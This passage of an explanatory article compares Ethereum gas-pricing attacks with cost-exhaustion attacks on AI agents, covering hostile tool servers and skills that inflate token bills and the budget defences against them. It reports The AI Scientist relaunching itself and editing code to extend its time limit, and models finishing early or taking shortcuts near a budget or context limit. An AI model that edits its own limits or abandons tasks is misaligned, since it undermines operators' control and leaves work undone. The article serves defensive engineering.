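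A separate depth limit can also expose a cycle that a higher turn limit would hide. When a run crashes at 25 steps, developers often raise the limit. Suppose each trip round a cycle takes four steps and the model breaks out on the tenth trip. The run crashes at a limit of 25, and somebody investigates. If the limit is 100, the run finishes after about 40 steps with a correct answer and passes any test that checks only the answer. The only sign of trouble is the bill, which Pan says is typically three or four times as high as expected for such runs, again without data. A depth limit of three would have stopped the nesting on the first trip, with an error that pointed to the cause.

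Buterin's objection still applies to agents, because adding a depth limit to a budget gives every tool a second way to fail. A refund tool that relies on an inner agent may work when the main agent calls it and fail when a sub-agent calls it at the maximum depth. On Ethereum, attackers used the depth limit to make payments fail in this way. An agent's harness can reduce the risk by checking that enough depth remains for a tool's calls before the tool starts, just as it checks the budget.

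## How do attackers exploit what a meter misprices or leaves uncounted?

Attackers look for work that takes far more time or money than the meter records, then trigger as much of it as the limits allow. In 2016, attackers on Ethereum used operations that cost almost no gas but forced every computer on the network to read from disk. With agents, attackers exploit gaps between limits, such as a cap on the number of turns that doesn't account for their length. Raising prices helped on Ethereum because attackers pay for their own gas, but it does little for agents because the operator usually pays for work triggered by someone else's text.

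### The attacks of 2016

On 22 September 2016, Ethereum's computers began taking 20 to 60 seconds to check some blocks. Wilcke (2016) issued the alert in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*. The attacker's transactions used an operation called `EXTCODESIZE` about 50,000 times per block. This operation, which returns the size of another contract's code, had a low gas price but required a read from disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly than usual but never stopped completely.

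At 20 gas each, these operations used about a million gas per block, less than a quarter of the limit at the time, so the gas limit did not prevent them. Buterin and Swende (2020) explain in *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* that gas prices are supposed to estimate processing time, so that a limit on gas also limits time. If an operation takes t seconds and costs g gas, a block with a limit of G gas can take up to G × t/g seconds. An attacker can choose the operation with the highest ratio of t to g, so a single underpriced operation determines the worst case, even if every other price is right.

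Developers first asked users to enlarge their caches, which keep recently used data in fast memory, and asked miners to cut the gas limit by about two-thirds, to 1.5 million. Another attack soon followed, using `SUICIDE`, an operation that deleted a contract and sent its money to another address. This cost no gas, even if it created a new account at that address, and the new accounts filled the computers' memory. On 13 October, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended a temporary limit of 500,000 gas. That left room for only 23 plain transfers per block, when many users were already struggling to get their transactions accepted.

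The lasting remedy was EIP-150, which changed the price list as well as introducing the 63/64 rule:

| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| Get the size of another contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Delete a contract | 0 | 5,000, plus a charge for any account it creates |

At the new price, 50,000 code-size queries would need 35 million gas, nearly eight times what a block could hold before the emergency cuts.

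### Prices that were still wrong

In *Broken Metre* (2020), Perez and Livshits tested how well gas charges matched the work computers did. They reran about two and a half months of transactions from 2018 and timed individual operations. Division cost the same 5 gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Raising a number to a power cost about ten times as much gas as division but was 40% faster.

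They also compared whole transactions from before and after EIP-150. The correlation between gas and storage use (where 1 is a perfect correlation) rose from 0.775 to 0.907, but the correlation between gas and processor time stayed near 0.5. EIP-150 improved the prices that attackers had just exploited and left the others mostly unchanged. Caching also made accurate pricing harder, because some programs ran about ten times faster when the data they needed was already in memory.

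Perez and Livshits then used a computer search to find contracts that did the most work per unit of gas. On average, these ran more than 100 times slower than typical contracts. One block of 9.9 million gas took about 93 seconds to process, so ordinary computers would have fallen behind the network. The researchers reported the problem privately and received a $5,000 reward.

*Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes an early proposal for dealing with the threat, which was to add a penalty whenever a transaction looked up an account that didn't exist. But a computer has to search for the account before it can apply the penalty, so the work is already done even if the transaction has too little gas left to cover it. An outer contract could keep running after such a failure and cause more of them, so Ethereum's developers abandoned the proposal. Budget tools that count the cost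 of a model call only after the reply have the same weakness.

The Berlin upgrade of April 2021 instead charged more only for data that a transaction hadn't already read. Under Buterin and Swende's draft, the first read of a stored value costs 2,100 gas, and later reads in the same transaction cost 100 because the computer still has the value in memory. On a test network, the change raised average gas use by only about 2.4%.

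Meanwhile, the developers of Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, rearranged its data so that it could find a record in one step instead of following a chain of them. Swende and Szilagyi report how long 25 million gas of hostile reads took with each change:

| | Old data layout | New data layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| New prices | 3.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

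Making the reads faster helped about twice as much as making them more expensive.

### Several meters instead of one

Even accurate prices may not suit every mix of work. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a separate network that uses Ethereum's price list but has lower fees and more capacity. On Ethereum, writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas that contracts used. On Base, reading from storage took 29.2% and computation 24.3%. Ethereum's mix shifted toward computation when its gas limit doubled during the year.

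They also found that Base's permanent records grew by 435 gigabytes in 2025 and Ethereum's by 30. A sender pays for a new record once, on the same scale as a brief calculation, but the network's computers have to keep the record indefinitely. Simple transfers used only 6.7% of Ethereum's gas but caused 15.4% of this growth, because many of them created new accounts.

A changing mix matters because a computer's processor and disk have separate limits, though it doesn't prove that any price is wrong. Suppose the processor can handle 30 million gas of calculation per block, and the disk can handle 30 million gas of reads at the same time. With a single limit of 30 million, a block full of calculation leaves the disk idle. Raising the limit to 60 million would let a balanced block use both fully, but an attacker could then fill a block with 60 million gas of reads, twice what the disk can handle.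 Separate limits of 30 million for calculation and reads would allow the balanced block while ruling out the attacker's.

The network can also give each resource its own price, which rises when use exceeds a target and falls when use is below it. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (2022) compares two separate prices with one combined price in a toy experiment. With separate prices, the use of each resource stayed closer to its target, more transactions fitted into a block, and the system adjusted well when the mix of transactions suddenly changed. A simulation with only two resources gives little evidence of how much a real network would gain.

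Glamsterdam's separate charge for new permanent data is a partial solution. Heimbach and Babel point to another proposal, EIP-8011, which would divide gas into more components. But a transaction can then run out of one resource while it has plenty of the others, so senders have more limits to estimate. Even a single limit is hard to estimate reliably, as Heimbach and Babel found when they repeated gas estimates using slightly older versions of the network's records. The result changed for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46% on Base.

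### What an agent's limits leave uncounted

An agent's harness may count turns, tokens or dollars, and each of these leaves something for an attacker to increase:

| Limit | What an attacker can still increase |
|---|---|
| Turns per run | The number of tokens in each turn |
| Output tokens per call | The number of calls, and the input to each one |
| Total tokens per run | The share of output tokens, which usually cost more |
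| Dollars per run | The number of runs |

An agent that rereads its whole history every turn and adds 2,000 tokens each time reads 420,000 tokens over twenty turns. If a hostile tool makes each addition ten times as long, the agent reads 4.2 million. A cap on output tokens wouldn't catch this, because the extra tokens are input. A per-call cap also doesn't limit the whole run, since n calls capped at M output tokens each can produce n × M, and it may not cover a reasoning model's hidden tokens.

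A denial-of-wallet attack uses these gaps to make a victim pay for useless computation. The name comes from cloud computing, where customers also pay by use. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security for language models, describes how usage-based billing turns an ordinary overload into an economic attack. The service may stay online while its owner's bill grows.

### Correct answers at hundreds of times the cost

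Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a hostile tool server that still returned the right result in the end. They used six models on 464 tasks from two collections of tool-use problems, ToolBench and BFCL, and limited each model call to 16,384 output tokens. The largest increase was for Mistral Large on BFCL:

| Condition | Average output tokens per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 87 |
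| Overthink, an earlier attack that lengthens reasoning in one call | 1,397 |
| Overthink, repeated over six tool calls | 9,049 |
| Zhou and colleagues' attack, written by hand | 37,937 |
| Zhou and colleagues' attack, tuned automatically | 57,255 |

The last figure is 658 times the first. In 78.2% of cases, the attack took effect and the agent still solved the task. With the ordinary server, the agent solved 83.8% of tasks, so an operator who checked only the answers would have noticed little difference.

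The 658-fold increase is in output tokens, not dollars, and it is so large partly because the ordinary run was so short. Across all six models, attacked runs averaged between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, while ordinary runs averaged between 87 and 1,298. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. Six calls at the maximum length would produce 98,304 tokens, so the attack used much of what the per-call limit allowed.

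Other users of the same hardware suffered too. An ordinary workload running alongside the attacked agents slowed by about half on average.

Software that looked for suspicious text or behaviour caught less than 3% of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra work looked like a normal part of using the tool. Caps on tokens or tool calls for the whole session limited the cost, but the attack adapted to use as much of each allowance as it could. The tests used a simulator and tasks that needed only one tool, so the increases might be different in a deployed agent.

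### A test with real bills

The attack in Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, first published in March 2026, ran in a full installation of the agent OpenClaw. The target was a user who installed a hostile skill, a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a new task. A later revision gives costs for three models. The table compares an ordinary request with the most intense version of the attack:

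| Model | Ordinary request | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

Gemini and DeepSeek returned the expected result in every setting. Claude did so in the two milder settings, but in the most intense one it spent the dollar and failed.

These increases are much smaller than in the simulator, for two reasons. An ordinary OpenClaw request already has 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because the harness sends its instructions and the descriptions of installed skills with every call. The models also often wrote a short script to produce long text instead of writing it out themselves.

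The shortcuts reduced output but didn't stop the attack. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens, yet its input grew to 16 times the ordinary amount as the harness kept resending the history. About 90% of that input came from the provider's cache. Cached input usually costs less, and the dollar figures ignore this discount, so the true bills would be lower. Dong and Lu compared matched prompts with and without the attack, so the ratios show the increase over normal use.

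### Paying again for the same text

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this repeated billing in *Persistent Billable State*. In their scenario, the operator has already connected the agent to a remote service, and an attacker later gains control of what the service returns. Approving the service beforehand doesn't help, because its name, description and address stay the same.

A small test with the model GPT-5.5 isolates the effect. The agent had to retrieve a three-page document, and the service added 400 useless tokens to one or more of the pages:

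| Where the service added text | Extra input in call 2 | Extra input in call 3 | Extra input in call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page only | 404 | 407 | 404 |
| Every page | 404 | 812 | 1,214 |

The first row shows one piece of text billed three times. In the second row, 1,200 added tokens became about 2,430 billed tokens after three more calls. Like the rest of the history, this extra input grows quadratically with the number of calls. When the harness removed the useless text before the next call, the extra input disappeared and the agent still found the document.

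In the main experiment, which had 243 runs across six model families, the total input in one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. Any long session has a high ratio, though, and the honest agent that reads 420,000 tokens over twenty turns, starting from 2,000, would score 210. The dollar figures are more useful. The worst attacked session cost $3.40 and the average one $0.82, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost less than $0.03, although the ordinary sessions had a different task.

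In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave attacked and ordinary agents the same four-turn schedule. The attack raised the cost by at most 31%, and one version had almost no effect. Much of the damage in the larger experiment therefore came from keeping the agent going for many turns. Although a turn cap doesn't restrict the size of each turn, it limits how many times the operator pays for the same text.

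Deleting old tool results would also stop the repeated billing, but agents often need them. On twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only twice with each of two providers when those results were deleted. When the harness replaced the results with short summaries of the facts, agents succeeded ten times with one provider and eleven with the other. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model call.

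### Who pays for the attack

On Ethereum, the sender pays for the gas a transaction uses, even if the transaction fails. Swende and Szilagyi estimated in 2021 that filling one block would cost an attacker about 1.5 ether. The network also raises its base fee when demand is high, so an attack becomes more expensive the longer it lasts.

This deterrent failed in 2016 because the price was too low. Perez and Livshits estimate that an attacker could run about 1,500 of the code-size queries for less than a cent, so the 50,000 in a block cost less than 34 cents. EIP-150 made each query 35 times as expensive.

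Agents usually separate the person who causes the work from the person who pays for it:

| | Hostile Ethereum transaction | Agent run with a hostile tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the work | The sender | Whoever controls the tool's replies |
| Who pays for it | The sender | The agent's operator |
| Main harm | Slow blocks for everyone | A large bill, and sometimes slower service |
| Effect of doubling the price | The attack costs twice as much | The victim loses twice as much |

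The last row shows why EIP-150's remedy doesn't transfer to agent loops. Even if a model provider prices every token accurately, the operator still pays full price for useless work. If the provider raises its prices, the operator loses more while the attacker's cost stays about the same. The same is true when a tool server uses sampling to run its own work on the client's model.

An operator could pass the cost of tokens on to customers. This would discourage customers from wasting tokens themselves, but if a web page or a hacked service causes the waste, an innocent customer pays instead of the operator. There is usually no practical way to charge whoever wrote the text that caused the waste.

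Price isn't a perfect deterrent on Ethereum either. Perez and Livshits argue that a competitor, or a speculator betting against ether, might gain enough from slowing the network to justify the fee. But an attacker there at least needs money, and needs more of it when the gas price is higher.

Agent operators therefore have to rely on limits, which they can't expect the tools to supply. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for MCP servers and the software that connects to them. Only 17 had any relevant safeguard, and only one limited cost. Zhang and colleagues also reported the repeated-billing problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, who replied that the host application, which includes the harness, is responsible for controlling what goes back to the model. This division is reasonable, since only the harness has both the whole conversation and the operator's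 budget.

### Separate budgets for each part of a task

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a defence that gives each part of a task its own budget. For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to change a flight and refund a bag fee.

1. **Divide the task.** Before the run, the operator's software sets out the two subtasks and the order in which the agent must do them. The agent can't add more.
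2. **Grant a budget once.** Each subtask gets a single token allowance, based on what the more demanding honest runs needed. Retrying or restarting doesn't renew it.
3. **Reserve before each call.** The software reserves each model call's maximum cost from the allowance.
4. **Check the result.** A subtask counts as finished only when the airline's own records show the change. A message from the agent or a tool isn't enough.
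5. **Recover within a limit.** If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software can resume it using a separate recovery fund. All the subtasks share this fund, and nothing refills it.

If each failure brought a fresh allowance, an attacker could obtain more tokens just by causing failures. The fixed recovery fund prevents this.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The comparison agent had the same task plan but none of the budgets or checks. These are the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash with each attack at its strongest:

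| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Reduction | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 percentage points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

Without an attack, the defended and undefended agents both used about 180,000 tokens and solved 76% of the tasks with Qwen. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defended agent solved 86% and the undefended agent 83%, again with nearly the same token use. The defence therefore did little to hinder honest work overall, although results varied by subject. With the defence added, Qwen's success rate fell from 69% to 64% on retail tasks and rose from 90% to 100% on airline tasks.

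The defence did best against the very large result because that attack had wasted the most. False errors raised the undefended agent's use by only about a fifth, so the defence could save little. Repeated useless text was the hardest case because the agent failed more of its tasks, even though the defence prevented most of the extra use.

Chen and colleagues didn't compare the method with a simple cap on tokens per run, so their experiment doesn't show whether a method this complex is necessary. The method also needs a task that the operator can divide up in advance and business records that can confirm each part. An airline has both, but an agent doing open-ended research may have neither.

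### Loose caps and tight caps

A higher spending cap makes a task harder to interrupt but lets an attacker waste more money. Suppose a task costs $0.08 without an attack. With a $1 cap, an attacker can waste $0.92 and the task will still finish. With a $0.10 cap, the task will still finish if the attacker wastes $0.02, but wasting $0.03 is enough to stop it. In general, if the task costs c and the cap is B, the operator can lose up to B per run, and an attacker must waste more than B − c to stop the task.

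Ethereum's emergency limits in 2016 involved the same choice, since smaller blocks left less room for ordinary transactions as well as for the attack. Attackers can also use a tight limit against the user. In insufficient-gas griefing, a hostile forwarder supplies too little gas for the user's request to succeed.

A tight cap can interrupt legitimate work even without an attacker. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls stopped all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed eight to twelve steps. In another, agents with a fixed budget of $0.10 finished 13 of 24 tasks. In nine of the 11 failures, the agent was interrupted after completing nine of its ten milestones. An attacker could have stopped many of the remaining tasks by wasting very little of the budget.

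To interrupt fewer honest agents, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the fixed turn limit with one that also considered whether the history was growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and together with their other limits it still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But a recorded attack can't adapt to a new limit the way Zhou and colleagues' attack did.

The other change released money in stages. The agent started with a limit of $0.10, which could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 after the harness verified its progress. It finished 22 of the 24 tasks. Since this agent could spend up to 60% more, a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done just as well for honest tasks. Staging has a clearer advantage during an attack, because an agent making no progress never gets past the first $0.10.

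Chen and colleagues' recovery fund is also meant to keep attackers from using a tight budget to stop an agent's work. Without the fund, the defended agent solved only 21% to 31% of its tasks, depending on the attack. With it, the agent solved 55% to 64%, and the recoveries used less than 40% of the fund. Part of the benefit may come from the way the software rebuilds the conversation from verified records and leaves out the suspicious material. An agent that received the same number of extra tokens but kept the attacker's text might waste them too.

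A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. If an attacker can trigger 1,000 runs with a cap of $0.10 each, the operator can lose $100. A daily cap of $50 for the whole service would halve that loss, but once the attacker had used it up, every other customer's agent would stop until the next day. Separate daily caps for each customer would protect the others, unless the attacker can cheaply open new accounts, each with its own allowance.

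## Does an agent behave differently when it knows its budget?

Agents sometimes behave differently when they know their budget, but the effect is hard to predict. Web-search agents that received a running count of their remaining searches answered slightly more questions correctly. Coding agents that were told their token budget did no better than agents given an unrelated sentence. Some models finish too early when they seem to be near a limit. A stated budget may help an agent plan, but it can't replace a limit that the harness enforces.

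### Stated budgets and enforced budgets

A smart contract can check how much gas it has left, but it can respond only in the ways its author programmed. A language model receives its budget as text, and its response isn't fixed in advance. It may choose a plan that uses less of the budget, carry on as before or skip steps to finish sooner. It may also try to change the limit if its tools allow it.

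*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes between limits that an operating system imposes on a program from outside and a budget that an agent has to reason about. An operator can use either one alone, for example by having the harness stop an agent at 50,000 tokens without telling it the limit, or by stating that limit in the prompt without enforcing it.

### A placebo test

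*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. The agent repaired short Python programs, and after each attempt it learned how many hidden tests the program had passed. The main experiment used 136 programs, each run four times in every condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

Adding any sentence to a prompt may change a model's behaviour, so one group of agents received a placebo, a sentence of similar length that described the task as part of a batch and didn't mention a budget.

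| Cap enforced? | Extra sentence | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Without an extra sentence, enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Much of this reduction probably came from stopping runs that were making no progress. A quarter of the runs without a cap continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs must account for most of the tokens in that condition.

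Stating a budget without enforcing it did little to restrain the agent. The average run used six times the budget, and 121 of the 544 runs reached the safety ceiling of about 26 times the budget.

Under an enforced cap, agents that were told about it had a success rate 4.4 points higher at repairing programs than agents that received no extra sentence. A placebo sentence raised the rate by 7.2 points, so the 4.4-point gain is not evidence that knowing the budget helps. The 2.8-point difference between the two sentences could be due to chance, and the confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than 0.7 points from stating the budget instead of the placebo. With a tighter cap, stating the budget may have done slight harm. A countdown after each turn did no better than a neutral message, and none of three other wordings helped noticeably.

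The size of the cap mattered more than how the prompt described it. On a separate set of 18 programs, the success rate was 63% with enough tokens for one attempt and 82% with enough for four.

These results come from small open models working on short programs. An agent with a budget for two attempts has little to plan, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from knowing the budget on longer tasks or with stronger models. Nabi and colleagues also tried only one placebo, so they can't tell why the placebo helped.

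### Using a larger budget

Search agents have more to plan because they can follow one lead for a long time or try several. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate limits on web searches and on pages opened. The researchers then added a Budget Tracker. After every tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining, along with advice on how to search when the budget is large or small.

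They tested the tracker with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require persistent searching:

| Limit per tool | Budget Tracker? | Correct answers | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, raising the limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches. The agents usually stopped because they had an answer or were stuck, even with most of the budget unused. With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as the untracked agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. It cost more than an untracked agent with the same limit, because it searched more and opened more pages.

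Across three models and three sets of questions, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These gains are small, and some of the variation may be noise, since accuracy in the table rose by two points between limits of 30 and 100 although the agents ran almost the same number of searches. The tracker also combines a count with advice and an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so they can't show that the count itself helped.

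A more elaborate system, BATS, checks how much of its budget remains before deciding whether to pursue a lead, switch to another or start again. It answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice as many as the basic agent. Part of the gain came from making further attempts until the budget ran out; a version that stopped at its first verified answer scored 18.7%.

### When a smaller budget produces more text

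A stated budget can be so small that the model disregards it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, to add up the hours of someone's after-work activities:

| Budget stated in the prompt | Tokens in the reply |
|---|---|
| None | 258 |
| 50 | 86 |
| 10 | 157 |

All three replies gave the right answer. The 50-token budget shortened the reply by two-thirds, although the model still exceeded the limit. With a 10-token budget, the reply was nearly twice as long as with the 50-token budget. Han and colleagues call this pattern token elasticity, and they also found it with a second model and on college-level mathematics questions. They attribute it to the model reverting to its usual, longer reasoning when it can't meet a tight limit.

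If the harness had enforced the 10-token limit, it would have cut off the reply before the answer. Because the limit was only stated, the model could finish, but it used more tokens than a planner relying on that number would have expected.

To find a useful budget, Han and colleagues start with the length of an ordinary reply and halve the stated budget repeatedly. They stop when the answer becomes wrong or the reply stops getting shorter. This requires knowing the right answer, so for new questions they first ask the model to estimate a suitable budget. The estimates reduced token use by 67% on average and accuracy by less than 3%. These were single replies from models that are now two years old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current agents.

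### Estimating what remains to be done

To plan around a budget, an agent needs some idea of how much of it the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, could estimate this. The researchers recorded complete runs of four kinds of task, including fixing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a certain turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

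In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better at estimating the cost. Opus 4.7 solved the most software problems, but its estimated range contained the true cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 solved fewer, but its range contained the true cost 44% of the time.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Lin and colleagues calculated that a harness that stopped each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

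Other tests show that agents often misallocate their budgets. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), some questions required an expensive deep-research tool. GPT-5.4 used it for none of 115 questions when the budget was too small to cover it, and for only three when the budget was ample. A Gemini model made the opposite mistake, using deep research on questions that a cheap search could answer. It did this 1.4% of the time with a small budget and 19.4% with a large one.

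*R³-Bench* (2026) gave models a single token budget to share across a set of problems. Four of the six models substantially changed strategy in only 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, and the other two never did. When the budget was tight, most models missed problems mainly because they had spent the tokens elsewhere.

Training can improve how agents handle budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained with a running count of their total and remaining budget. They learned to combine several requests in one step and adapted to budgets they hadn't encountered in training. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains small models to respond to special markers that the software inserts while they are reasoning. The models kept closer to their budgets, and their accuracy was 4.9% higher on average than that of comparable methods.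 Lin and colleagues found that training raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% when predicting whether a task was feasible. Its cost estimates improved less, and about half of its ranges still didn't contain the true cost.

### What Anthropic's models are shown

Developers who use Anthropic's models can now turn on a token countdown for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the company's servers insert the number of remaining tokens as the model works, so it can prioritize and finish in an orderly way. The feature is in beta for most recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but Claude Code doesn't support it.

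Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, is enforced, but it only cuts off the output of a single request, so the two settings together don't cap a whole run. Ye and Tan also point out in their work on agent contracts that prompting alone can't enforce a strict budget.

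The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text only once, however often the harness resends it. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 420,000 tokens over twenty turns, the countdown would fall by only about 40,000, so an operator can't rely on it to limit spending.

Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use before choosing a budget. In an earlier version of this guidance, it warned that a model given far too small a budget may refuse the task, attempt only part of it or stop early. Its example was 20,000 tokens, the minimum Anthropic accepts, for several hours of coding. Refusing may be sensible when the agent can't finish the task, but an operator who has forgotten about the budget could mistake the refusal for a fault in the model.

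### Finishing early

Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a different countdown, which shows after each tool call how much of its context window remains. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its documentation said the countdown would help prevent the model from abandoning tasks too soon. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later reported that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached the context limit, a behaviour some developers call "context anxiety".

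Anthropic's engineers report that shortening the history didn't solve the problem. They instead had the harness start a new agent with an empty context and a structured note about the work so far. This adds the risk that the note leaves out something the new agent needs to continue properly.

Cognition noticed similar behaviour when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, on Sonnet 4.5. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model took shortcuts near what it treated as the end of its context and consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition addressed this partly by turning on a version with a million-token context window.

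Neither company's account gives rates or a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that models become less accurate as their context fills up, which is another possible cause. Starting with an empty context would help in either case. Cognition's remedy, a larger window, is better evidence that the apparent limit mattered, because it makes the end seem further away without shortening the history.

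The problem may also be specific to one model. Anthropic tried the same harness with the later Opus 4.5, and presents the problem as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can go out of date. Only Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic is retiring, and Haiku 4.5 still receive the automatic count.

Taking shortcuts to save tokens is different from breaking a rule, such as skipping a safety check the operator requires. The budget experiments described here measured success, cost and accuracy of estimates, so they can't show whether a tight budget makes agents more likely to break rules.

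### The AI Scientist

The best-known case of a system changing its own limit dates from August 2024. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had built The AI Scientist, which used language models to propose research ideas, write and run experiment code, and draft papers about the results. Sakana reported several incidents in which the system's code used far more resources than its developers intended.

In one run, the system added a command to its experiment to launch itself again. Each copy could launch another, so the number of running programs grew until a person stopped them. In other runs, when experiments exceeded the developers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

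These incidents show that a model with permission to edit code may edit the part that restricts it, but not that the model wanted to keep running or escape control. Its task was to get an experiment to finish, and an experiment that ran out of time produced an error. Programmers often respond to such an error by raising the limit, and models learn from programmers' code. The relaunch may have been a bug. Sakana acknowledged that it had done little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on, and recommended stricter isolation.

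### Keeping the limit out of reach

An agent may try to raise its own limit because of a programming habit, a misunderstanding or a hostile instruction in a web page. Whatever the reason, the harness should make the change impossible, as Ethereum does for contracts, whose code can't raise the gas limit that the sender signed.

An agent with a command line can often edit any file its user account can edit. If the harness runs under the same account, this may include the file that sets the budget, the record of past usage and the code that compares them. An operator should keep all three under a separate account or on another computer, where the agent's tools can't change them.

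The limit must also cover any copies that the agent starts. If the agent has the password for the model provider's service, a new copy can call the model directly and bypass the harness. A gateway can prevent this by holding the password outside the agent's reach and counting every call against the original task's budget. Limits on processor time, storage and the number of running programs need similar protection, because a program that keeps relaunching itself can overload a computer without calling a model.

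The agent can still receive a countdown of its remaining budget and a way to request more. A person, or software that the agent can't alter, would decide whether to grant the request. With this arrangement, an agent that misreads or ignores its stated budget may do worse work, but it can't use more than the operator has allowed.
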